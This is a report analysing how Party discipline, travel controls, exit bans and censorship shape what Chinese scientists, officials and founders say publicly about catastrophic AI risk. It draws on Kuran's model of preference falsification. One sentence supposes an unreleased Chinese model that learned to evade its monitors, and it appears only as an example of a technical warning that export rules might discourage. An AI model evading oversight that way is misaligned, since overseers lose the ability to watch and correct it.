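# Political constraints on what researchers and officials in China say about AI risk

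## Why is it hard to know what Chinese experts think about AI risk?

China and the United States lead the world in developing advanced AI. Chinese scientists, company founders and officials speak publicly about its dangers. They do so in a one-party state, where the Chinese Communist Party sets the goals of AI policy, its censors remove some kinds of criticism, and people who displease the Party can lose money, their jobs or their freedom. Foreign governments and researchers still have to rely largely on these statements to judge whether anyone with influence in China fears an AI disaster and might agree to limits.

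Evidence of what Chinese experts think about AI risk is mixed. In May 2023 three Chinese scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that places extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named them as Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. This statement goes further, calling for a ban on building AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything, until scientists broadly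 agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

Yet few people in China publicly ask for AI development to slow down. In the summer of 2026, the head of OpenAI, executives of Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require a slower pace, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for one. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found the Chinese technical and policy community "in no way embracing" the idea. It also reports that, in conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community voiced growing concern and an interest in slowing down. A reader abroad has no obvious way to tell which of the signatures, the near-silence on slowing down and the reports of private interest reflects what people believe.

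In this report, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Loss of control means AI systems acting in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. The phrase is standard in Chinese policy texts, and President Xi Jinping used it in a speech in July 2026. A person's stated view is what they say where others can attribute it to them, and their private view is what they believe or say in confidence. Self-censorship means withholding a view to avoid a penalty. Preference falsification means stating a different view from the one you hold because of expected rewards or penalties. For example, a professor who changes the subject when a journalist asks about slowing AI development is self-censoring, and the journalist learns little. If the professor calls a slowdown foolish while privately wanting one, that is preference falsification,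 and the journalist is misled about the professor's view.

### Where the rewards and penalties come from

Many of the rewards and penalties for AI experts in China come from the Party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government bodies, universities and institutes it directs. In 2017 the government set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Wang (2026) writes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that once the leadership marks a technology as strategic, the state uses directives, regulations, subsidies, state-backed finance, procurement and research funding to push local governments, companies, banks and research institutions in the same direction. This affects university laboratories' grants and companies' contracts and credit.

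This steering leaves room for argument. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how policy has shifted between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong Chinese leaders thought their technology and economy were. Intellectuals have considerable leeway where leaders have not settled on a position, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found a growing number of Chinese sceptics who complain openly about hype, poor coordination, safety and effects on labour. Experts in China can therefore say a good deal about AI, though they may be rewarded for some statements and penalised for others.

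### Kuran's model

The economist Timur Kuran worked out how such penalties affect what people say in public. He set out the idea in a 1987 article and developed it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) separates three things that a speaker weighs.

Put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. For the present subject, let 0 stand for building AI as fast as possible and 1 for a deliberate slowdown. Call the speaker's private view *x*, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their stated view *y*. The worth to the speaker of stating *y* is then

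*V*(*y* | *x*) = *I*(*y*) + *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

*I* is the good the speaker expects their statement to do by changing the outcome. *R* is reputation, the rewards and penalties that other people attach to the statement. *N* is integrity, which is highest when *y* equals *x* and falls as the difference between them grows, because people dislike saying what they do not believe.

Kuran's 1989 paper leaves out *I* because one voice among very many has almost no effect on the outcome. The speaker treats the outcome as given and considers only *R* and *N*, so a person can badly want a change and still have no reason to ask for it.

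Suppose a computer science professor in Beijing privately favours a slowdown, so that *x* = 1, and a foreign journalist rings in late September 2026 to ask about it. A few days earlier, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw the whole American debate as a way to contain China. Agreeing with Americans who want a slowdown now looks like siding with the United States. The professor can give roughly four answers. The numbers are invented, with perfect candour scoring zero for integrity, and only the order of the totals matters.

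| Answer | Reputation | Integrity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Development should slow down." | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| "A slowdown would be a mistake." | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Changes the subject | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| "Development and security must advance together." | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The professor gives the last answer, which is close to an official formula. A colleague who sincerely believes the formula would answer in the same words, and the journalist could not tell them apart. The Chinese case differs from Kuran's 1989 model, in which a middle position earns no reputational reward, because political parties tend to punish free-thinkers, and silence is not an option. On AI, the approved position in China is itself a middle one, so worried people can comfortably take it.

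The calculation so far leaves out the chance that the interview brings about a slowdown. Suppose the professor values a slowdown at 1,000 on the same scale. If one interview has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, that adds a negligible 0.001 to the value of the candid answer. But some Chinese scientists have far more influence than that. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that academics fill government advisory bodies. Wen Gao, a laboratory director who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of human-level AI, has lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. For someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing about a slowdown, that chance is worth 10, more than enough to outweigh the penalty. But such a person would presumably use that influence in private meetings, and might lose it by giving the interview. *Review of Timur Kuran,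 Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) makes the general point that people who hope to sway a decision may exaggerate or conceal how extreme their position is. The views of the most influential scientists could therefore be among the hardest to infer from their public remarks.

The penalties also depend on how many other people are speaking. In Kuran's model, each camp rewards its own members, and a larger camp rewards them more, so each person has a threshold, the share of others who must speak up before that person will join them. In one of his illustrations, opposition shrinks to nothing if people expect less than a fifth of society to support it and grows to unanimity if they expect more, even though private opinions are the same in both cases. One of Kuran's examples is Iran, which a CIA study found to be an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy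 fell. In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, he argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves. Wanting to slow AI down is much milder than wanting to be rid of the regime, and nobody has shown that a hidden majority in China wants a slowdown. But if the mechanism operates there, Chinese experts may misjudge one another too, and asking a well-connected insider what colleagues think will not be enough to find out.

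Rasmusen's sharpest criticism is that people also learn from each other. A professor who hears every respected colleague dismiss a slowdown may conclude that they know more, and sincerely come to agree. To an outsider, this looks the same as falsification. People also conform without pressure from a state. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, which Rasmusen cites from Kuran's book, 32 percent of subjects gave an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of some lines after hearing actors give it first. So uniform opinion among Chinese experts is weak evidence that they are afraid to disagree, unless other evidence also suggests it.

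### Hidden worry and displayed worry

People may worry about AI without saying so, like the imagined professor, or say they are worried when they are not. Foreigners who overlook hidden worry will conclude that they have nobody to talk to. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in America: the country must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The argument depends on the claim about China, and hidden worry would make that claim look better supported than it is. Wang largely takes the view that worry is hidden, attributing the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent". But most of her cases concern surveillance, labour and the crushing of civil society, so they don't show that a computer scientist who talks about extinction faces as much pressure.

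People may also express more worry about AI risk than they feel. Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, inferred that a policy that few people privately believe in can win strong public support if people benefit from supporting it. A prominent person may be repeating a message on instruction. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests it is plausible that some experts take up AI safety to place themselves among the world's technical visionaries, especially those whose interest is recent and thin. Commercial interests may also play a part. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China and a professor at Tsinghua, is also chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI systems. Governments have their own motives. Sheehan noted that when China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in Britain in 2023, it also kept its seat in international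 talks, and he could not tell whether it signed out of genuine concern or as a diplomatic manoeuvre.

Foreigners who take public expressions of worry about AI at face value will overestimate how many allies they have in China. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. It presents quotations from Xi, other leaders and Chinese scientists as evidence of a desire to coordinate. The quotations are real, but how much support a negotiator could draw from them depends on how many are ceremonial, which a list of quotations doesn't show.

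Most of the remarks in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* come from speeches and articles in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. That is decent evidence against the strongest form of this suspicion, that Chinese warnings are meant to mislead foreigners. It doesn't rule out domestic motives such as funding and prestige. Kuran's *R* offers a rough test for those: a statement reveals more about speakers when they stand to lose more by making it. By that test, signing a call to prohibit superintelligence should count for more than another promise to keep AI under human control, a goal Xi himself has endorsed.

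### Whom each speaker answers to

The political consequences of a statement depend on who makes it. Officials answer to their superiors in the Party and government. When a foreign ministry spokesperson called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", the remark was good evidence of the government's position but almost no evidence of what the spokesperson thinks about AI. Others take their cue from the government's position. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) watched officials and academics choose their words carefully on stage at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, giving companies signals to interpret.

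Scientists in universities and state-backed institutes answer to their leaders, to the agencies that fund them and to the ministries they advise. They also care what colleagues abroad think of them. These audiences want different things, which often makes scientists the most ambiguous speakers on AI risk. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a mid-2025 interview he said that one should not blunt a spear for being too sharp, and should build stronger shields instead. He gave no sign of having changed his mind about the letter. His published words are consistent with a change of mind, a move to safer wording, or a belief that the two statements don't conflict.

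Company staff answer to founders and investors, and the founders answer to the state. According to Sheehan, Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. Wang adds that they have seen what happens to entrepreneurs who look too independent. As a result, they say little about either their ambitions or their fears. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews, and for a long time several American experts insisted that Chinese laboratories were not seriously trying to build human-level AI. Thompson recounts that a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 then showed that Liang was devoted to building it. One exception is Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, whom the Future of Life Institute lists among the signers of its superintelligence statement. People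 also move between companies and universities. Ya-Qin Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before he went to Tsinghua, and he was a professor when he signed statements in 2023 and 2025.

### One word for safety and security

Even a sincere public statement can mislead in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and only context shows which is meant. In July 2024 the Party leadership published a major policy decision with a short clause on AI, which Sheehan translates directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." It could also be translated as "Establish an AI security supervision and regulation system." An English reader will picture an inspectorate for dangerous models in the first case, and perhaps an office that guards against hackers or forbidden content in the second.

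The Party's English version translates *anquan* as "safety", and Sheehan thinks the context supports this. The clause appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, which suggests large-scale threats to the public, though it also directly follows a call for stronger cybersecurity. Elsewhere, *anquan* clearly means "security". Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes require *anquan* evaluations, which were meant to stop politically sensitive content and breaches of citizens' economic and social rights. Wang argues that Beijing considers regime security a core part of "AI safety".

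The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which is convenient for a professor speaking to a journalist. The professor can call for more work on *anquan* with human extinction in mind, and an official can agree while thinking of leaks and banned topics. The journalist's translator has to choose one English word, and that choice may decide whether readers abroad think the professor is worried about AI risk.

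## What rules and penalties do speakers in China face?

Chinese authorities are not publicly known to have punished a researcher for a statement about catastrophic AI risk. But they have punished people for speaking out on other subjects, and since 2025 they have tightened control over which AI experts can travel abroad. Anyone deciding what to say about AI has to guess how far these rules and cases would apply.

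### Officials and Party members

Nearly all senior officials belong to the Communist Party, as do many professors and executives, and the Party enforces its own disciplinary regulations on top of the law. The Party issued a trial version of these regulations in 1997 and new versions in 2003, 2015, 2018 and 2023, according to 任's Chinese guide to them, *学习贯彻新修订的《中国共产党纪律处分条例》*.

The 2015 version banned *wangyi* of central policy, a term usually translated as "improper discussion". The Diplomat's *A New Taboo in Chinese Politics* (2015) explained that members may not disrupt the Party's unity by making negative remarks about the general direction of the leadership's policies. Party punishments range from a warning to expulsion, and Global Voices' *Fears of a Political Purge Grow in China as Editor and Professor* (2015) reported that improper discussion could bring expulsion. Within six weeks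 of the announcement, a professor and the editor-in-chief of the Xinjiang Daily, a state newspaper, had lost their jobs for improper discussion.

The wording doesn't specify which remarks are improper. In November 2015 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, defended the ban in an article by Han Hui, a university lecturer. Han argued that people had misunderstood the ban and that improper discussion does nothing for democracy inside the Party. China Media Project's *Improper readings of "improper discussion"* (2015) includes a translation of the article. The Party allows some criticism, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese Communist Party introduces new rules on what members can say* (2021) reports that a separate set of rules gave members more detail on how to voice it. A member who doubts a policy therefore has reason to raise the doubt internally, where outsiders won't hear it.

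The Party has since become stricter. Under the 2023 revision, as William Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post, members can face expulsion even for privately reading works that disparage Party policy. In 2024 the Party's disciplinary watchdog warned that public statements contradicting the Central Committee's decisions were "absolutely not allowed", according to the South China Morning Post. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, found that the number of people the Party disciplined rose by half after the 2015 revision, probably because the revision created more political and organisational offences. But that total covers every kind of misconduct, so it doesn't show how many people were disciplined for something they said.

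Under the written rules, a Party member is fairly safe warning that AI could escape human control, since Xi has said so himself. Calling publicly for China to stop building more capable AI is riskier, because leading the world in AI is a central policy. No one outside the Party can say whether its disciplinary bodies would treat such a call as improper discussion, and they are not known to have done so.

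### Academics

A Party committee heads each public university in China and makes sure that staff know the rules. In April 2024, the propaganda department of Beijing Institute of Technology's Party committee sent Party branches across the university a study pack, *“党纪学习教育”学习专刊（第 1 期）* (2024). The department suggested using it in the half-day that teachers spend on political theory each month. Besides the Party regulations, the pack contains the law on disciplining public employees and the rules on disciplining staff of public institutions, so it also matters to academics who are not Party members. A second pack, *“党纪学习教育”学习专刊（第 2 期）* (2024), followed in May and explained the latest revision of the Party regulations, which had added 16 articles and changed 76. The packs are good evidence that academics know the rules, but they don't show how often the university enforces them.

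Academics also depend on the state for their posts and most of their grants. A funding agency can reject a proposal because of the applicant's public remarks without saying so. Fear of losing funding is therefore a plausible reason for caution, but it is very hard to document. No reported case connects a lost grant or a blocked promotion to a warning about AI.

Restrictions on foreign travel are better documented. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reports that Beijing has for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) likewise reports that employers have long held the passports of academics and other public employees. An academic who wants to attend a safety meeting in Europe may therefore need permission from the institution that decides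 on their promotion.

The reporting on AI researchers describes approval for trips, but it does not establish whether a professor needs approval to speak to a foreign journalist, or how often universities refuse it. If universities commonly require approval, the interviews that foreigners read come disproportionately from people whose views their universities were happy to see published.

### Company staff

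Until recently, travel controls mostly affected people on the state's payroll. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to a summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, officials feared that the travellers would give away secrets about China's progress, or that the United States would have them detained and use them as bargaining chips. Canada had done something similar in 2018, when it arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request. Local officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai passed on the advice, and GZERO Media (2025) noted that there was no official ban. But people who did travel had to give a detailed report of whom they had met, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting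 the US*. This reporting requirement may matter more than the travel advice to someone who wants to speak frankly to a foreign colleague about AI risk.

Around the same time, three people familiar with DeepSeek told The Information, an American technology publication, that the company's executives had restricted foreign travel for some research staff. Two others said that the provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the travel limits were the company's idea or the government's.

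By May 2026 the government was clearly involved. Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. In September the controls reached some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of further Bloomberg reporting, says that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. It isn't clear whether this applies to the families of everyone the officials chose.

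These reports all rest on anonymous sources, but China has also published some rules. A State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 allows several kinds of exit ban. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in ways that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this ban. It also allows bans of six months to three years for people who do something illegal abroad that harms national security and interests. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation, in which case they needn't tell the person at all.

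宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at a Chinese firm, note in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country. The approvals that Bloomberg describes therefore seem to rest on other, unpublished instructions. The regulation is vague. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only from actual cases.

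The regulation does not mention opinions about AI risk. A researcher who tells a conference in London that AI could kill everyone has not exported any technology, but describing how an unreleased Chinese model learned to evade its monitors might count as doing so. The rules could therefore discourage the detailed, technical warnings that foreign experts would find most useful, without affecting general ones.

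The travel controls probably also affect what people say in China, because researchers who need permission for every trip, and perhaps for a child's trip too, have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who grant it. The controls' stated purpose is to prevent technology leaks, and there is no evidence that officials use them to punish opinions.

### Manus and Jack Ma

The best-known exit ban in the AI industry followed a business deal. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. The following March, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Afterwards officials told them they could travel within China but not leave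 it while regulators reviewed the deal, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In late April the commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Such bans are routine in China for people who may be under investigation, Fortune (2026) reported. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control organisation, says that the new regulation gives bans like the one at Manus a clear legal basis. Xiao and Ji were in trouble for selling a company to Americans, and neither had said anything controversial about AI risk. Other founders could learn from the case that moving a company's headquarters abroad does not put its leaders out of the government's reach.

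Jack Ma's case did begin with a speech. In October 2020 Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted the stock-market listing of his financial company, Ant Group, and Ma largely withdrew from public life. Wang calls this a five-year disappearance, which is a little too strong, since Ma appeared in a video in January 2021. She adds that Chinese authorities have often made business executives "disappear", and have done so more under Xi. Some return quietly to work, some go to prison, and some die in custody.

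Ma's case is often used to explain why Chinese technology founders say so little. It only partly applies to AI risk, because Ma was complaining that regulators held companies back, while a founder who warns that AI is dangerous is, if anything, giving regulators a reason to do more. Ma's experience would be a closer match for a founder who said the government was handling AI recklessly, and it gives founders good reason to avoid that kind of criticism.

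### The COVID-19 papers

The Chinese government has controlled a scientific subject as well as individual people. In 2020, it decided which papers researchers could publish on the origin of COVID-19.

The instructions followed a meeting on 25 March 2020 of the Joint Prevention and Control Mechanism, the national body in charge of the pandemic response. Nature's *China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research* (2020) describes a notice dated 7 April that appears to come from the Ministry of Education. It required universities to get approval for any study of the virus's source, first from their academic committee and then from the ministry's science and technology department. This applied to journal articles, preprints and blog posts. For all other COVID-19 papers, the academic committee had to assess their "academic value and timing".

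Accounts differ on who gave final approval. According to Information Age's *China to control COVID-19 published research*, papers went from the ministry to a State Council taskforce, which had to approve them before a university could submit them. Jung (2020), in *China censors research on coronavirus origins*, reported that a notice from the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan instead required approval from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Outsiders know about the system only because universities posted the instructions online. Fudan University in Shanghai soon took its copy down, and the Wuhan notice survived only in a cached version.

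The rules' effect on publication is less clear. According to a CNN report carried in KVIA's *Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research, amid US-China row on virus origin*, a medical expert in Hong Kong met no such vetting in February while working on a clinical paper with colleagues in mainland China. That suggests a change within two months. But in a fuller version of the report, N1's *Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research*, the editorial director of a Chinese epidemiology journal said that papers on COVID-19 had always needed approval from three levels of organisations, which took a long time. A Chinese researcher, speaking anonymously, feared that the government could now suppress findings that contradicted its account. None of these reports identifies a paper that the new rules stopped, or estimates how many they stopped. Such an estimate would be very difficult, because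 journals never see papers that a ministry has turned down.

The Chinese government could do the same with AI research. The notice came 13 days after the meeting, and the orders went through ministries and university committees that also oversee computer scientists. There is no sign that the government has done this for papers on catastrophic AI risk, which is also a less threatening subject for it than the origin of COVID-19 was. In April 2020, China and the United States were arguing over who was to blame for a pandemic that had already killed more than 100,000 people, and a single paper could have strengthened the case against China. A paper arguing that some future AI might escape human control blames nobody in particular. The precedent would be much more relevant if a Chinese model caused a serious accident and a university team wanted to publish how it happened.

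The approvals would also not cover much of the relevant work. Universities could hold back COVID-19 papers because they employed many of the people writing them, but a large share of China's leading AI researchers work for private companies. The government would have to go through those companies to control what their researchers publish, as it already does with passports.

### What the lack of AI cases shows

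Wang's examples of silenced critics include Lao Dongyan, a law professor who lost her social media account after criticising surveillance, but no one the authorities punished for talking about extinction or loss of control. The coverage of travel controls and exit bans names no such person either. These sources are weaker evidence than a systematic search that found no cases, and they would also miss quieter penalties, such as a refused trip or a warning from a Party secretary.

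Some evidence suggests that speaking out is fairly safe, at least for prominent scientists. Ya-Qin Zhang probably would not have signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence if his 2023 signature had done him much harm, and Huang Tiejun was still giving interviews two years after he signed the pause letter.

But few people have gone that far, and a small group can escape punishment by luck. If ten scientists spoke out and each independently ran a 5 percent risk of a serious penalty, the chance that all ten would escape would be about 60 percent (0.95^10), so a clean record would be unsurprising. With fifty scientists, the chance would be only about 8 percent, and a clean record would be decent evidence that the true risk was below 5 percent. The actual risks are not independent, though, because a change of mood among the leadership could put everyone who had spoken out at risk simultaneously.

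A 5 percent risk of punishment can also be enough to keep people quiet. The imagined professor in Beijing gave the candid answer a reputation score of −6, which is the expected value of a 5 percent chance of a penalty worth −120, such as losing a career. The professor may have based the 5 percent on what happened to Jack Ma, Lao Dongyan or the editor in Xinjiang, none of whom said anything about AI catastrophe. That estimate may be badly wrong, but it would still keep the professor quiet.

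The experience of a few famous professors is also a poor guide for everyone else. Zhang is fine, but both Zhang and Huang have international reputations, and punishing them would attract attention abroad. A doctoral student who needs a first job, or an engineer whose employer holds their passport, has less protection.

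## Which statements about AI are censored, and which are tolerated?

Chinese censors have deleted posts about AI surveillance, access to foreign AI tools and self-driving crashes. They have mostly tolerated complaints about jobs, fraud and wasted investment. They are not known to have deleted any warning that AI could escape human control.

### How a post disappears

Private companies do most of the deleting. Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship* that the government can hold a platform liable for illegal content even if the company didn't know it was illegal. The official categories of illegal content are long and vague, and the government rarely tells companies which words to block. Blocklists differ between companies, which suggests that companies write their own. If the government issued a complete list, platforms could safely leave up anything that wasn't on it. Without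 one, they have reason to delete anything that might be illegal.

Software checks each new post against the platform's list of sensitive words. Some words are enough to block a post on their own, while others matter only in combination. A worker at a Chinese search engine said that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive only when "Xinjiang" appears with it. The software deletes a flagged post or sends it to a human reviewer, who may check more than 10,000 items a day. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) says that large platforms now also use AI to scan text, photos and videos, and that people still judge the ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that self-censorship weakens these systems because it leaves the software fewer examples to learn from.

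The filters also make mistakes. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) reports that a Tencent platform apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's 105th anniversary. A single deleted post about AI is therefore poor evidence that any official objected to it.

Platforms can hide a post without telling its author. Since 2012, Weibo, a microblogging site similar to X, has made some users' posts invisible to everyone else while letting those users believe they had posted successfully. Platforms also suspend accounts and report influential users to the government. The authorities sometimes send platforms specific orders, such as one in August 2023 to remove a band's songs, videos, lyrics and merchandise but leave up content criticising the band. Law writes that the authorities also asked media platforms to retract a video from September 2025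 in which microphones picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality.

Companies don't always obey censorship directives, because popular posts attract users. Batke and Edelson cite Blake Miller's study of censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo, which found that platforms ignored some directives for commercial reasons. So a post that stays up may not have the government's approval.

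### What censors deleted in 2011

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) is the best-known study of what Chinese censors remove. In the first half of 2011, the researchers used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly which posts had disappeared. They collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts, usually within a day.

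The researchers had ranked the topics by political sensitivity beforehand, but the ranking mattered surprisingly little. Censors deleted 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16 to 17 percent on the others. The kind of event people were discussing mattered more. The researchers found 87 sudden surges in posting and matched each to an event. For each surge, they took the percentage of posts that censors deleted and subtracted the percentage deleted on that topic at other times. For example, if censors normally delete 4 percent of posts about a town but delete 31 percent during a riot there, the difference is 27 percentage points.

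That was also the average for events with what the researchers call collective action potential. These involved protests or crowds, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. The average was −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Censors also deleted pornography and criticism of censors. During events that might bring people onto the streets, they removed posts supporting the government as well as posts attacking it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, they heavily censored a false rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had set off a rush to buy salt.

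If this still holds, censors would usually leave up an essay arguing that AI will kill everyone but remove a call to gather outside an AI laboratory.

Later studies make the first half of that prediction less certain. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, noticed that many posts in the 2011 sample coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticise policy proposals. Censors may be less tolerant of criticism that the government hasn't requested. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that censors target collective action but finds that this can't explain all their decisions. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied which users platforms report to the government, and found that a user's influence and a post's spread mattered more than the post's subject. The 2011 data also predate Xi's rule and come from blogs and forums, not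 short-post services like Weibo.

The government has reasons to leave some criticism online. Qin, Stromberg and Wu conclude that it weighs threats to its stability against the useful information that social media provides. For example, leaders who want to know whether provinces are wasting money on AI have a reason to let economists criticize the spending.

### Surveillance, foreign tools and crashes

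Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, is the best-documented critic of AI whom censors have silenced. On 31 October 2019 she published an essay on WeChat, translated as *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology*, opposing a plan to screen Beijing subway passengers by their faces. She wrote that the "hysterical pursuit of security" had brought "complete suppression and panic", as quoted in The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019). People shared the essay widely, according to China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan*, and there is no known report that censors removed it at the time.

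Censors were much less tolerant during the pandemic. On 29 January 2022, Lao wrote on Weibo that the authorities were using the pandemic as a pretext for controlling people through technology. The post lasted less than 20 minutes, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy. That May, censors deleted another of her posts, about big-data surveillance under the zero-COVID policy. It included the line "I'm human, not a zoo animal," according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*. Two days later she tagged the Supreme People's Court in a post asking for laws to limit facial recognition. In September her Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was suddenly empty. Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes*, could not establish how or why, but noted that a Party congress was a month away.

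Lao was back on Weibo by the summer of 2024. On 26 July the internet regulator and the police ministry published a draft plan for a national internet ID, which would let the government verify people's identities across all platforms. Lao and a Tsinghua colleague, Huang Yusheng, objected. Weibo banned them both, and more than eight critical articles disappeared from the Chinese internet, according to *Former aid to New York governor arrested, Released journalist detained again* (Wang, 2024), a bulletin from the American democracy group Freedom House. China Media Project dates Lao's ban to 7 August and says she had been defending her earlier criticism. On 27 August the authorities announced that the ID would be optional.

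The government had invited comments on the draft until 25 August, so platforms were removing criticism of the policy while officials were still asking for feedback. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 findings, even after Gueorguiev and Malesky's correction. Lao's large following may explain the difference, or censors may have become stricter. The concession suggests that officials still took some of the criticism into account.

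There is much less evidence about foreign AI tools. In her 2026 article, Wang writes that the state has censored articles urging the government to allow such tools, articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and warnings that AI will lower the quality of creative work. She gives no dates, authors or titles, and no other account of these deletions has surfaced. In *Midjourney's fate in China*, Jiang describes a somewhat similar case, in which a WeChat account's post offering Chinese users a trial of Midjourney, an American image generator, vanished within a day. But the post was an advertisement, and the account's owner may have removed it.

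Deleting requests for foreign tools would at least fit the 2011 findings. Asking for ChatGPT to be available in China amounts to asking the government to loosen its control of the internet, which comes close to criticising the censors.

The censorship of self-driving crashes fits this pattern less well, because crashes are ordinary news unless people start to organise around them. *China is testing more driverless cars than any other country* (June 2024) reported that censors were limiting online discussion of crashes and other safety incidents to restrain public fears. The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024) noted that the government had issued no statistics on such incidents. People therefore had little information for checking the industry's safety assurances.

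In late March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a highway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi said the car was in assisted-driving mode when it warned of obstacles ahead, and that the driver took control one second before it hit a concrete barrier. The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025) reported that censors had suppressed news of earlier accidents, but that news of this one spread quickly. The police ministry issued a warning about the technology. Regulators later limited approvals for more advanced systems to two companies in restricted areas, according to Semafor's *China dials back robocar ambitions after deadly crash* (2025).

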